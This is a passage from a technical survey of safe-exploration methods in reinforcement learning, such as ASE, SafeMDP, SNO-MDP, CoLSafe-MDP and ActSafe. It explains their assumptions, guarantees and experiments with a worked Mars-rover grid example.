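Other methods use the assumption without analogies. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024), the agent's task is a formula in temporal logic. The agent tries each state-action pair a set number of times and rules out any next state that hasn't appeared. It therefore has to take every action in every reachable state, which a rover near a crater can't do safely.

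### The five assumptions

The agent knows all rewards in advance, and a negative reward marks a dangerous state-action pair. The rover therefore knows where the craters are, but not which moves might put it in one. The paper then makes five numbered assumptions:

1. **A safe seed.** The agent starts with a set of pairs, $Z_0$, that is closed, has no negative rewards and is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state in the set to any other without leaving it. The seed makes the first steps safe, and it has to be communicating so that the agent can practise all over it without getting stuck.
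2. **A connected safe region.** $Z_{\text{safe}}$ contains every pair from which some policy returns to the seed with probability 1 and without a negative reward. This set must also be communicating. A way back exists by definition, so the assumption adds only that the agent can get to every part of the region from the seed.
3. **Reasonable travel times.** The quantity $H_{\text{com}}$, the communication time, limits how long it takes to get around inside a communicating set. Without such a limit, reaching the next place to practise could take exponentially long.
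4. **A known minimum transition probability**, $\tau$.
5. **Enough analogues.** If an action at the edge of the agent's current safe set is safe, it must have a safe route back whose pairs all have close analogues inside the set. Otherwise the agent could never certify the action, however long it practised.

The guarantee against dangerous actions depends on the seed, $\tau$ and the analogies being correct. The other assumptions affect only performance. If there are too few analogues, for example, the agent stays safe but keeps to a smaller area than necessary.

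A suitable seed can be hard to supply. On the rover's grid, no patch of open ground away from the edges can be closed. From the easternmost square in such a patch's northernmost row, driving north or east leaves the patch, driving west may make the rover slip out to the north, and driving south may make it slip out to the east. The seed therefore has to use the edges of the grid, where a blocked move leaves the rover in place. The three northernmost rows work if the rover may make any move in the first two but only drive north from the third, which gives a seed of 90 state-action pairs.

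### How the safe set grows

Each time the widths change, ASE looks for pairs to add to its safe set. As an example, let rows 1 to 7 of the grid be soil with one crater at row 5, column 5. Row 8 is sand, and rows 9 and 10 are soil again. All soil behaves alike, and we count a blocked move as the move the rover attempted. The rover has practised all four moves on soil in the seed until the widths are below 0.05, and it has never driven on sand. ASE proceeds as follows:

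1. **Candidates.** It lists every pair outside the safe set that has a width below $\tau/2$ and no negative reward. These are the 266 remaining moves on soil. They include driving south from the crater's northern rim, because that move carries no negative reward itself. The danger comes one step later.
2. **Reachable pairs.** Starting from the safe set, it follows possible transitions through the candidates and drops any candidate it can't reach. This removes the 80 moves in rows 9 and 10, since every route there crosses sand. That leaves 186.
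3. **Returnable pairs.** It works outward from the safe set again and keeps each pair that has some chance of leading back. In this example all 186 pass. Even driving south from the northern rim passes, because a sideways slip would leave the rover on soil. This step would remove the moves on the floor of a basin that the rover could drop into but not climb out of.
4. **Closed pairs.** It removes pairs until the rest, together with the safe set, is closed. On each of the four squares next to the crater, only the move directly away from it survives, so 12 moves go. In row 7, driving south may end on sand, and so may a slip while driving east or west. Only driving north survives there, which removes another 30 moves.
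5. **Repeat.** Removing pairs may have cut off the only way to or from others, so ASE runs steps 2 to 4 again on what is left, until the set stops shrinking.

The rover adds the remaining 144 pairs to its 90 and can now drive almost anywhere on the northern soil. It has certified the one safe move on each rim square without having visited any of those squares.

Step 3 requires only some chance of return, but step 4 makes return certain. In the final set, the rover always has a certified move, and from every square it has some chance of getting back to the seed within a limited number of moves. It can therefore keep trying safely, and will eventually return with probability 1.

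The rover couldn't establish this by driving home a few times. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) studies policies that are certain to reach a target. If the smallest possible transition probability $\tau$ is known, the agent will observe progress toward the target within a finite number of samples, because a shortest route of $n$ moves has a probability of at least $\tau^n$. For five moves and $\tau = 0.1$, this bound is one in 100,000. The paper distinguishes observing progress from verifying a certificate. ASE gets its certificate from the list of possible next squares.

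If the ground changes gradually, the set grows more slowly. With a difference of up to 0.02 per square, only adjacent squares have $\Delta$ below 0.025. The rover can certify moves in the next row. Before it can go further, it must drive there and practise again, about 38,000 times for each analogue. The direct test for possible outcomes would let it use analogues four squares away.

### Three policies and when each one acts

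The rover doesn't need to certify the whole grid if its goal is nearby. ASE plans toward the goal first and then practises only what that plan requires. It uses three policies:

- **The goal policy** earns the highest reward under the most favourable model that the widths allow, as in MBIE. It avoids pairs that the agent has marked as unsafe.
- **The exploration policy** earns a reward of 1 for each pair that the agent currently wants to practise.
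- **The switching policy** earns a reward of 1 for getting onto the goal policy's route.

The exploration and switching policies have a reward of minus infinity for any pair outside the certified safe set, so they never leave it.

Before each move, the agent computes all the pairs that the goal policy might visit from the start under the agent's favourable model. If any of these pairs is outside the safe set, the agent explores. If all of them are in the safe set and the agent is on the route, it follows the goal policy. If they are all in the safe set but the agent is off the route, for example because it has just finished practising, it follows the switching policy until it reaches the route.

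To choose what to practise, the agent looks at where the goal policy would leave the safe set. Suppose the rover's goal is in row 10, and the goal policy would leave the set by driving south from row 7 onto the sand. The width for driving south on soil is already small, so the agent looks at the move that might come next, on sand, where the width is large. It searches its safe set for pairs within $\tau/4$ of that move. If the seed contains some sand, the exploration policy sends the rover there to practise.

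If the seed has no sand, the search finds nothing. The agent marks as unsafe the moves where the route left the safe set and computes a new goal policy without them. The new policy may include another crossing, which the agent rules out in the same way. This repeats until the policy leads to the best reward on the northern soil. The assumption that there are enough analogues justifies this, because a crossing that was safe in the paper's sense would have had a close analogue. If the assumption is false, the rover gives up a goal it could have reached safely.

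With a goal on the northern soil, the rover would never practise on sand at all, even if the seed had plenty of it.

### The guarantee

The standard PAC-MDP criterion counts a rover in a crater as performing optimally. Roderick and colleagues define a stricter criterion, Safe-PAC-MDP. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent must never receive a negative reward. The number of steps at which it does more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the safe-optimal policy must also stay below a polynomial in $|S|$, $|A|$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, $1/(1-\gamma)$, $1/\tau$ and $H_{\text{com}}$. The safe-optimal policy is the best policy that uses only state-action pairs in $Z_{\text{safe}}$.

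They prove that ASE meets this criterion, and believe it was the first algorithm with both guarantees in a random environment. They say that only Moldovan and Abbeel had dealt with unknown, random dynamics before, and that this earlier work gave the agent a function for computing transitions from visible features such as height, whereas ASE has to learn the transitions. Earlier methods based on Gaussian processes treated the true dynamics as deterministic.

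Roderick and colleagues present the data saved by practising only for the goal as an experimental result, which the theorem doesn't prove. The theorem also doesn't compare ASE with policies that go somewhere safe and stay there for good. The paper calls such a place a "safe island" and distinguishes two kinds. Suppose the rover can drop over a ledge onto a plain of firm soil. The plain is a true safe island if there is no way back up, and a false one if there is a way back over a sand ramp that the rover hasn't certified.

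A false safe island would break the guarantee. The plain may have no sand to practise on, so the rover might never be able to certify the ramp. The rover would be undamaged, but the best safe policy would take it back up to better rewards, so it would fall short of that policy at every step for ever. This can't happen on a true safe island, because the best safe policy has to stay there too.

To enter true islands and avoid false ones, an algorithm would have to check every possible return path from every island. Roderick and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings, so they exclude from $Z_{\text{safe}}$ all places with no way back. A rover running ASE will therefore pass up a rich plain below the ledge, which doesn't count as a loss under the theorem.

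### Experiments

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in a grid world and a platform game, with five trials in each. They compared it with MBIE, R-MAX and $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes picks one at random. They also tested existing methods that they had modified to be safe. The table shows the average number of unsafe states visited.

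| Method | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE and the modified safe methods | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| $\varepsilon$-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |

MBIE visited 85 unsafe states, far fewer than R-MAX, presumably because it explores less exhaustively. But a rover would not survive visiting even one.

The absence of failures matches the theorem's prediction, but five trials add little evidence. A method that failed in 45% of trials would still complete five without a failure 5% of the time. Confidence in a much smaller failure probability has to come from the proof and its assumptions. The experiments are more informative about how much data the methods need, since the modified methods were also safe and ASE learned substantially faster than they did.

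### Starting from different knowledge

ASE's agent knows which states are dangerous and has to learn how its actions work, whereas the agent in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* knows the transition probabilities and has to learn which states are dangerous. Each state has an unknown danger level and is unsafe if that level exceeds a known threshold. The agent measures the level in the states it visits and uses a Gaussian process to predict it in nearby states, assuming that it changes gradually from state to state. Like ASE, the method starts with a safe seed and expands it. A state joins the safe set if it is safe, has a safe way back, and can be reached without passing through states that fail either test.

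*Safe Stochastic Explorer* would suit a rover with known slip probabilities but no map of the craters, provided that the danger rises gradually toward them. A rover with neither the map nor the slip probabilities could not use either method without changes, because ASE needs the rewards to find its candidates and *Safe Stochastic Explorer* needs the transition probabilities to check for a way back.

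*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* drops the assumptions of a safe seed and a finite list of states. It uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why an agent needs some help. The agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell which is which. ASE's agent would stay in its seed and try neither. Heaven isn't in $Z_{\text{safe}}$ because the agent couldn't return from it, so missing it doesn't count against the agent.

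An agent with a mentor can do better, because the mentor can show it which action to take. The paper proves that as the run gets longer, the agent's average loss per step compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The chance of an early, irreversible fall that the mentor would have avoided must also approach zero, because a fixed chance would make the agent's total loss grow in proportion to the length of the run, which the theorem rules out. But operators can't set that chance to 5% for a run of a given length, as they can with ASE's $\delta$.

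Learning without a finite list of states also takes more data. The total loss over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the dimension of the state space. For a rover with a continuous position, $n = 2$, so halving the average loss per step takes 64 times as many steps.

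## Extending a safe region step by step through continuity

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* belongs to a family of methods that infer which states are safe rather than where actions lead. These methods assume that safety changes gradually between neighboring states, so if one state has a wide safety margin, its neighbors have some margin too.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) develops this approach in an algorithm called SafeMDP. Two later algorithms, SNO-MDP and CoLSafe-MDP, build on it. All three assume known, deterministic transitions and infer a safety function $g(s)$, such as the slope of the ground. The agent must stay in states where $g(s)$ is at least a threshold $h$.

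### One expansion on the rover's grid

Suppose for now that the rover never slips. It tips over on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, and its operators allow at most 25. Let $g(s)$ be 30 minus the slope of square $s$ in degrees, which makes the threshold $h = 5$. The slope changes by at most 4 degrees per square, so the Lipschitz constant of $g$ is $L = 4$.

The safe seed is the three northernmost rows. The rover has measured $g = 18$ on all of their squares, give or take 3, so the lower bound $l$ is 15 and the upper bound $u$ is 21. SafeMDP now looks for squares to add:

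1. **Safety.** A square $s$ at distance $d$ from a square $s'$ in the safe set passes if $l(s') - Ld \ge h$. Measured from row 3, the result is $15-4 = 11$ for row 4, 7 for row 5 and 3 for row 6. Rows 4 and 5 pass, and row 6 fails.
2. **Reachability.** The rover must be able to get there in one move from the existing safe set. This leaves row 4, while row 5 has to wait for the next round.
3. **Returnability.** There must be a way back to the existing safe set through squares that passed the first test.

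If every confidence interval contains the true value, no unsafe square can pass, because the true $g(s)$ is at least $g(s') - Ld$. The same argument applies to every later expansion, so the failure probability $\delta$ is counted only once, for the intervals.

The rover then drives to row 4 and measures $g = 16$, again give or take 3. The lower bound of 13 there implies lower bounds of 9 for row 5 and exactly 5 for row 6, so both rows pass the safety test.

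The safe region can stop growing before the rover runs out of safe ground. A square can certify a neighbour only if its lower bound is at least $5 + 4 = 9$, so even with perfect measurements its slope must be at most 21 degrees. The rover may drive onto a square with a slope of 23 degrees, but it can't use that square to certify the next one. A strip of such squares across the grid would keep the rover from reaching a flat plain on the other side, even though it could have crossed the strip safely.

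### The cautious and the hopeful safe sets

The squares that pass all three tests with the lower bound $l$ form the cautious, or pessimistic, safe set, which the rover never leaves. Replacing $l$ with the upper bound $u$ in the safety test gives the hopeful, or optimistic, safe set. It contains the squares that the rover might still certify if further measurements turn out as well as the data allow. From row 3, $21 - 4d \ge 5$ holds for distances $d$ up to four squares, so the hopeful set extends at least to row 7.

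A flat square can lie outside the hopeful set because the ground around it is too steep for the square to be certified as safe. The formula therefore doesn't establish the claim in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) that everything outside the set is unsafe with high probability.

The gap between the two sets determines where measurements are useful. Another measurement in row 1 can't enlarge the safe set, because even a value of 21 there would certify squares only as far as row 5, and those are already certified. A value of 21 in row 3 would add rows 6 and 7. In SafeMDP, squares like those in row 3 are expanders, and the algorithm sends the rover to the expander with the widest confidence interval. This is usually a certified square at the border that the rover hasn't measured yet.

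Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state that this kind of inference can reach at a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$. The bound on the number of measurements grows with the number of those states and with $1/\epsilon^2$.

Like ASE, GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) doesn't map the whole safe region, and it learns about safety only where another algorithm proposes to go. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents it as an add-on for algorithms that don't account for safety. The other algorithm proposes a target from the hopeful set. If the target is also in the cautious set, the agent goes there. Otherwise, the agent takes measurements at certified states that could settle whether the target is safe, and GoOSE drops the target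 if the measurements rule it out. GoOSE also repeats the expansion between measurements until nothing changes. In a chain of $m$ states where each state's lower bound certifies the next, SafeMDP needs $m-1$ rounds and GoOSE needs one.

SNO-MDP, Wachi and Sui's algorithm, first expands the safe region and then maximises reward inside it. It can use an early-stopping test to decide when to switch. For this test, the agent plans as if every state that might be safe were safe, assuming the highest plausible reward for states outside the safe region and the lowest plausible reward for states inside it. If the best plan still stays inside the region, the agent stops expanding it. A more practical version also weights each uncertain state by the probability that it is safe. This version tends to stop sooner and keeps the safety guarantee, but it loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward.

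### Tests on Martian terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on height data for an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, with one state per square metre. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm limited it to 25. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. When the returnability check was removed, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety check, it crossed the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe move. Without expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

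These runs don't test the theorem, because Turchetta and colleagues set the confidence intervals by hand. By the paper's formula, their intervals extend about 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, but the theorem would require well over 100. They also certified moves directly from the intervals of a Gaussian process fitted to the heights, and used the Lipschitz constant only to choose expanders. The rover's safety therefore depended on the terrain smoothness assumed in the Gaussian process, which they had to tune.

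Wachi and Sui used another Martian site, a 40-by-30 grid with a limit of 25 degrees and artificial rewards. The table shows each method's reward as a fraction of what an agent would earn if it knew the terrain and rewards in advance.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, practical early stopping | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP, early stopping | 0.78 |
| SNO-MDP, full safety exploration | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

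None of the methods took an unsafe action. The early-stopping test accounts for most of the improvement over SafeMDP.

### CoLSafe-MDP: a cheaper estimate

Exact Gaussian process calculations take time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. This is a problem for a rover with a small onboard computer. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of the measurements within a distance $\lambda$. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, otherwise closely follows SNO-MDP.

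For each state, the agent stores the sum of the weights, the sum of the squared weights and the weighted sum of the measurements. A new measurement changes these sums only for states within $\lambda$ of it, so the update time doesn't depend on the number of earlier measurements.

If all measurements within $\lambda$ count equally and there are $n$ of them, the estimate of $g(s)$ is off by at most

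$$\beta(s) = L\lambda + \frac{\sigma}{n}\sqrt{2(1+n)\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+n}\Big)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level. This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all states and times together. As with pooled transitions, the width is a fixed bias, here $L\lambda$, plus noise that shrinks with more data. In the synthetic experiment, with $L = 0.08$, $\lambda = 1$, $\sigma = 0.04$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 400 states, the width is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below 0.08.

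CoLSafe-MDP accounts for changes in slope twice, once in this width and again when it certifies a neighbour. For our rover with $\lambda = 1$, the width is at least 4 degrees, and certifying the next square requires a further margin of 4 degrees. The estimated slope must then be at most 17 degrees, compared with 21 for perfect measurements. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm expands the safe set more conservatively than SNO-MDP and needs more iterations.

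They prove that the exploration phase ends after at most $D|S|N$ moves, where $D$ is the longest shortest path within the safe set and $N$ is the number of nearby measurements needed to reach the target width. For a target width of 0.1 on an open grid of 20 by 20 squares, $N$ is 97 and $D$ is 38, so the bound is about 1.5 million moves. They expect far fewer in practice, because each measurement also counts for neighbouring squares. They also bound the final policy's loss compared with the best safe policy. This bound seems to hold only if the best safe policy stays inside the certified set, and the paper doesn't prove that the algorithm certifies everything it could.

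On the synthetic grid, both CoLSafe-MDP and SNO-MDP with early stopping avoided violations and reached similar rewards. CoLSafe-MDP's running time barely changed between 50 and 300 iterations, while SNO-MDP's grew steeply. The second test used Martian terrain on a 40 by 40 grid, with a limit of 29 degrees and about a sixth of the squares unsafe.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP, early stopping |
|---|---|---|
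| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

The count of 1,979 can't be right, because this grid has only 1,600 squares, about 1,330 of them safe. Murali and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so their claim of nearly three times as many safe states is doubtful. The comparison would favour CoLSafe-MDP in any case, because early stopping is meant to leave safe states uncertified when they aren't needed. The difference in exploration time is more convincing, since it follows from how the two estimates work.

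The single violation is weak evidence about SNO-MDP in general, because Murali and colleagues had to choose different settings from the original paper's to reproduce its results. They used $L = 0.08$ both on Mars and on the synthetic grid. Their theorem, unlike SNO-MDP's, doesn't require a Gaussian-process model of the terrain, so their safety guarantee depends mainly on the value of $L$.

### Known slips

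*Safe Stochastic Explorer* extends GoOSE to random transitions whose probabilities the agent knows. Besides the return test described earlier, it has an arrival test, which requires every square where a move might end to be safe and have a way back. When our rover drives east along row 4, it may slip into row 3 or row 5. Under GoOSE, only the square to the east has to pass, but the arrival test also covers the squares to the north and south, so the rover can't drive along the edge of uncertified ground.

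The main test used eight simulated environments with extreme slipping, where the robot moved as intended with probability 0.35 and otherwise ended on one of the two neighbouring diagonals. In 80 trials, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* always reached the goal without a violation. GoOSE reached it in 35% of trials and violated the safety limit in the other 65%, although it could check its intended next state and plan again. With no violations in 80 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on *Safe Stochastic Explorer*'s violation rate is 3.7%.

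The version for continuous positions doesn't guarantee a way back, because tracking exact sets of states would take too much computation. It violated the limit in 6.8% of 425 runs and reached the goal in 70%, compared with 49.8% and 42% for GoOSE. The paper attributes most of the violations and failures to poor settings of the Gaussian process. When the robot gradually narrowed its confidence intervals each time it got stuck, it reached the goal in 88% of runs, but violations rose to 9.9%.

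In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far. The robot didn't know its true transitions, so the planner treated the unknown physics as random noise of a chosen size. With a noise variance of 0.000175, the arm succeeded in 82% of 55 trials and tipped a container too far in two trials. With a variance of 0.0002, it succeeded in 76% and never tipped a container too far. The experimenters used the assumed noise in place of a transition model, and had to choose its level without a guarantee that it covered the true behaviour.

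### Unknown moves without slips

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) applies continuity to the transitions themselves. The agent doesn't know where its actions lead, but the same action in the same state always has the same result. A state is safe if the agent can be certain of getting back to the seed from it, and the method uses no safety function.

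The agent assumes that similar actions in similar states lead to similar results. Suppose it once took action $a'$ in state $s'$ and landed in $s''$. If it now takes action $a$ in state $s$, it must land within a distance of

$$L_s\, d(s,s') + L_a\, d(a,a')$$

of $s''$, where $L_s$ and $L_a$ are known Lipschitz constants. Each past observation gives such a ball, and the outcome has to lie in all of them. If some action's possible outcomes all lie in the safe set, $s$ joins the set. The observations contain no noise, so the guarantee is certain if the constants are right, with no failure probability $\delta$.

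In one test environment, a robot jumps along a line. The seed is the firm ground between −3 and 3. Beyond that, mud shortens the robot's jumps more and more, until at 9 it can't move. The constants are $L_s = 3$ and $L_a = 1$. Suppose the robot has jumped 3 units to the left from position 3 and landed at 0. From 3.2, the same jump must end within $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ of 0, which is inside the seed, so 3.2 is safe. This one observation certifies every position up to 4.

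The method works here because the robot loses its mobility gradually. It would fail on our rover's grid, even without slips. A rover in a crater stays put, while a rover one square to the north can drive another square north. The two start one square apart and end two squares apart, so $L_s$ must be at least 2. Now suppose the rover has driven north from row 3 to row 2. The same move from row 4 could end anywhere within two squares of row 2, which includes row 4, so the rover can't rule out that row 4 is a crater. The same problem arises for any move from any unvisited square, so the rover would never certify a new square.

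To explore efficiently, the agent chooses the safe action that it expects to rule out the most possible outcomes, across all state-action pairs, per move needed to reach and try it. In both of Bıyık and colleagues' test environments, this worked better in the long run than choosing the action expected to expand the safe set most. In the second environment, where a robot jumps over hills, the agent that sought to expand the safe set got stuck near one end of its range and never explored the other. Even the better method hadn't certified the whole safe region after 600 actions.

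In both environments the state was a single number. With more dimensions, the agent faces the same exponential growth as adaptive cells, because it also assumes only continuity. Bıyık and colleagues suggest combining their approach with model-based methods to handle higher-dimensional problems. They also say that the guarantee would no longer be certain if the approach were extended to random transitions.

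## Keeping a policy safe under every plausible model of a continuous system

When outcomes are noisy, an agent can't rely on a single observation, and in a continuous system it almost never returns to exactly the same state to take another. It therefore has to estimate the dynamics from nearby data. Gaussian processes provide such estimates, with an uncertainty at every point. Under suitable assumptions, they also give a band that contains the true dynamics everywhere, so the agent can restrict itself to policies that are safe under every model in the band.

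### Predicting from two observations

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a prior mean (zero here) and a kernel $k(z,z')$, which sets how closely the function's values at two state-action pairs $z$ and $z'$ are linked. After observations $y$ with noise variance $\sigma_w^2$, the prediction and its variance at $z$ are

$$\mu(z) = \mathbf k(z)^\top (K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf k(z)^\top (K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf k(z).$$

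Here $\mathbf k(z)$ lists the kernel values between $z$ and the observed pairs, and $K$ holds the kernel values among the observed pairs.

Suppose the rover drives east along a track with a crater to the south. On each short drive, it slips south by an average of $g(x)$ centimetres, where $x$ is its position in metres. The slip on a single drive varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1 cm. We use the kernel $k(x,x') = 100\,e^{-(x-x')^2/8}$ for $g$. Before any data, the average slip has a standard deviation of 10 cm everywhere, and the average slips at positions two metres apart have a correlation of 0.61.

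The rover observes a slip of 5 cm at $x=0$ and 8 cm at $x=2$. For $x=1$, which it has not visited, the formula gives each observation a weight of 0.546 and predicts a slip of 7.1 cm, and the standard deviation drops from 10 cm to 1.9 cm. At $x=6$ the weights are only −0.11 and 0.20, so the prediction returns almost to the prior mean, at 1.1 cm, with a standard deviation of 9.9 cm. This low prediction is therefore not evidence that the ground at $x=6$ is safe.

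Repeating the same two measurements forever would only reduce the standard deviation at $x=3$ from 4.0 to 3.9 cm. To learn more about that position, the rover has to measure closer to it.

### A band that holds at every point

There are infinitely many positions, so the rover can't divide a failure probability among them as it did with 400 pairs. A theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan solves this. In the form that Vignola and colleagues use, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

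$$|f_j(z)-\mu_{n,j}(z)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)$$

for every pair $z$, every state variable $j$ and every episode $n$ at once, where

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{nT} + 1 + \ln(d_x/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $f$ is the true dynamics, $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $T$ is the number of steps per episode.

The user has to know $B$ in advance. It bounds the norm of the unknown function in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of functions built by adding up copies of the kernel centred at different points. The norm is large if the function takes large values or changes quickly. With the rover's kernel, a slip of 10 cm south at two positions two metres apart requires a norm of at least 1.12. A change from 10 cm south to 10 cm north requires at least 2.25 over those two metres and at least 8.1 over half a metre. A bound of $B=3$ therefore rules out such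 a reversal within half a metre. It also limits the average slip to 30 cm everywhere.

The information gain $\gamma_N$ is the most information that any $N$ observations could provide about the function. One drive provides at most 2.31 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A second drive at the same position adds only 0.34 because it mostly repeats the first, but a second drive far away adds another 2.31. For common kernels, $\gamma_N$ grows more slowly than the number of observations. It grows slowest for very smooth functions, because each observation also provides much information about nearby points.

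For two observations, $\gamma$ is 4.62. With $B=3$ and $\delta=0.05$ this gives $\beta = 7.15$. The table shows the resulting bands, cut off at the 30 cm limit.

| Position (m) | Predicted slip (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) | Band for the average slip (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | −2.1 to 12.1 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 1.9 | −6.6 to 20.7 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 15.0 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 4.0 | −22.0 to 30.0 |
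| 6 | 1.1 | 9.9 | −30.0 to 30.0 |

If the crater's edge is 25 cm south of the track, the rover can accept a drive at $x=1$ without having tried it. The average slip there is at most 20.7 cm, and the remaining 4.3 cm is more than four standard deviations of the variation between drives. The rover can't yet accept $x=3$ or $x=6$, though it would accept both if it used only the predictions.

To judge a whole policy, the agent requires it to be safe under the worst function in the band. As with worst-case evaluation on a grid, the guarantee covers all policies at once, so the agent can use the same data to choose among them.

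### Stability regions

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) used such bands in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* to keep a system near a target state while the agent learned. The system is deterministic, but the agent's measurements are noisy. A policy's region of attraction is a set of states from which the system converges to the target without leaving the set.

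To find such a region, they use a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step from a state with $v(x)\le c$ lowers $v$, the system stays in the region where $v(x)\le c$ and ends up at the target. The agent doesn't know the next state exactly, so it uses the highest value of $v$ that the band allows, which is at most $v(\mu) + L_v\beta\sigma$, where $L_v$ is the Lipschitz constant of $v$.

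The agent can check only finitely many states, so it adds a margin for those in between. If $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, $v$ must fall by more than

$$\big(L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v\big)\,\tau$$

at every grid point in the region, where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. If all three constants are 1 and $\tau=0.01$, the required fall is 0.03. Very close to the target, $v$ is already below 0.03 and can't fall that far, so the safety of that area has to come from the initial policy, which the user must supply.

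The agent then repeatedly adjusts the policy, finds the largest region that passes the test, and takes a measurement. Among the pairs whose next state is certain to lie in that region, it measures the one with the widest band. The current policy serves as a backup that brings the system back toward the equilibrium. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no measurement takes the system out of the true region of attraction, however long the run. This is the strictest kind of safety. They also prove that the agent eventually certifies a region at least as large as it could if it knew each safe pair's effect on $v$ to within a chosen accuracy.

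Their test system was a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it back up once it leaned too far. The agent started from a model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the agent's estimated region had grown substantially and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. But Berkenkamp and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. The band then holds with high probability at each state separately, not at all states together. With $\beta=2$, our rover would accept its whole track after two measurements, including $x=6$, although the average slip there could be 30 cm.

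The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits where the method can be used. The theory also assumes that the agent can measure at any state-action pair it selects, which in practice requires someone to reset the system or supply a simulator.

### ActSafe: exploring within a set of safe policies

ActSafe (As, Sukhija et al., 2025) keeps a set of safe policies instead of a region of safe states. A policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode stays within a budget, so a drive under a safe policy may still end in a crater.

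The agent starts with a small set of policies known to be safe. For each one, it calculates the highest expected cost under any model that has stayed within every band so far. It adds a new policy if, for some policy already in the set, this worst-case cost plus a bound on the difference between the two policies is within the budget. To expand the set, the agent first ignores reward and runs the safe policy expected to visit the most uncertain pairs. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward.

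As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs meets the budget. They also bound the number of episodes needed to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in the reachable set. The bound contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

In practice, the agent can't search all models for the worst one, so in the Gaussian-process experiments it simulated a number of random trajectories and used the least safe one. Over ten episodes each on a pendulum and on a cart with a pole, ActSafe never exceeded the limits. A version that planned only with the mean prediction did exceed them, as did an exploration method with no safety constraint. ActSafe earned less reward than either.

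### Falling back on a safe prior policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from a single cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or old data. This prior policy must stay within the cost budget under every model the agent initially considers possible. Its cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best permitted policy, so that it remains a good fallback wherever the agent ends up.

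While a new policy is running, the agent checks each action before taking it. It adds the discounted cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the prior policy from then on:

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

If the sum is below the budget $d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows the prior policy. For example, suppose the budget is 5, $\gamma=0.95$, and the rover has incurred a discounted cost of 3 after 20 steps. It can take an action with an estimated further cost of 4, because the total is $3+0.95^{20}\times 4\approx 4.4$. If the estimated further cost were 6, the total would be about 5.2, so the rover would follow the prior policy.

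To calculate $Q_n$, the agent simulates the mean prediction instead of searching for the worst model, and adds a penalty proportional to the standard deviation to each step's cost. The proof requires a very large penalty. With the numbers from the track in centimetres and a maximum cost of 1 per step, each centimetre of standard deviation adds about 27,000 to a step's cost.

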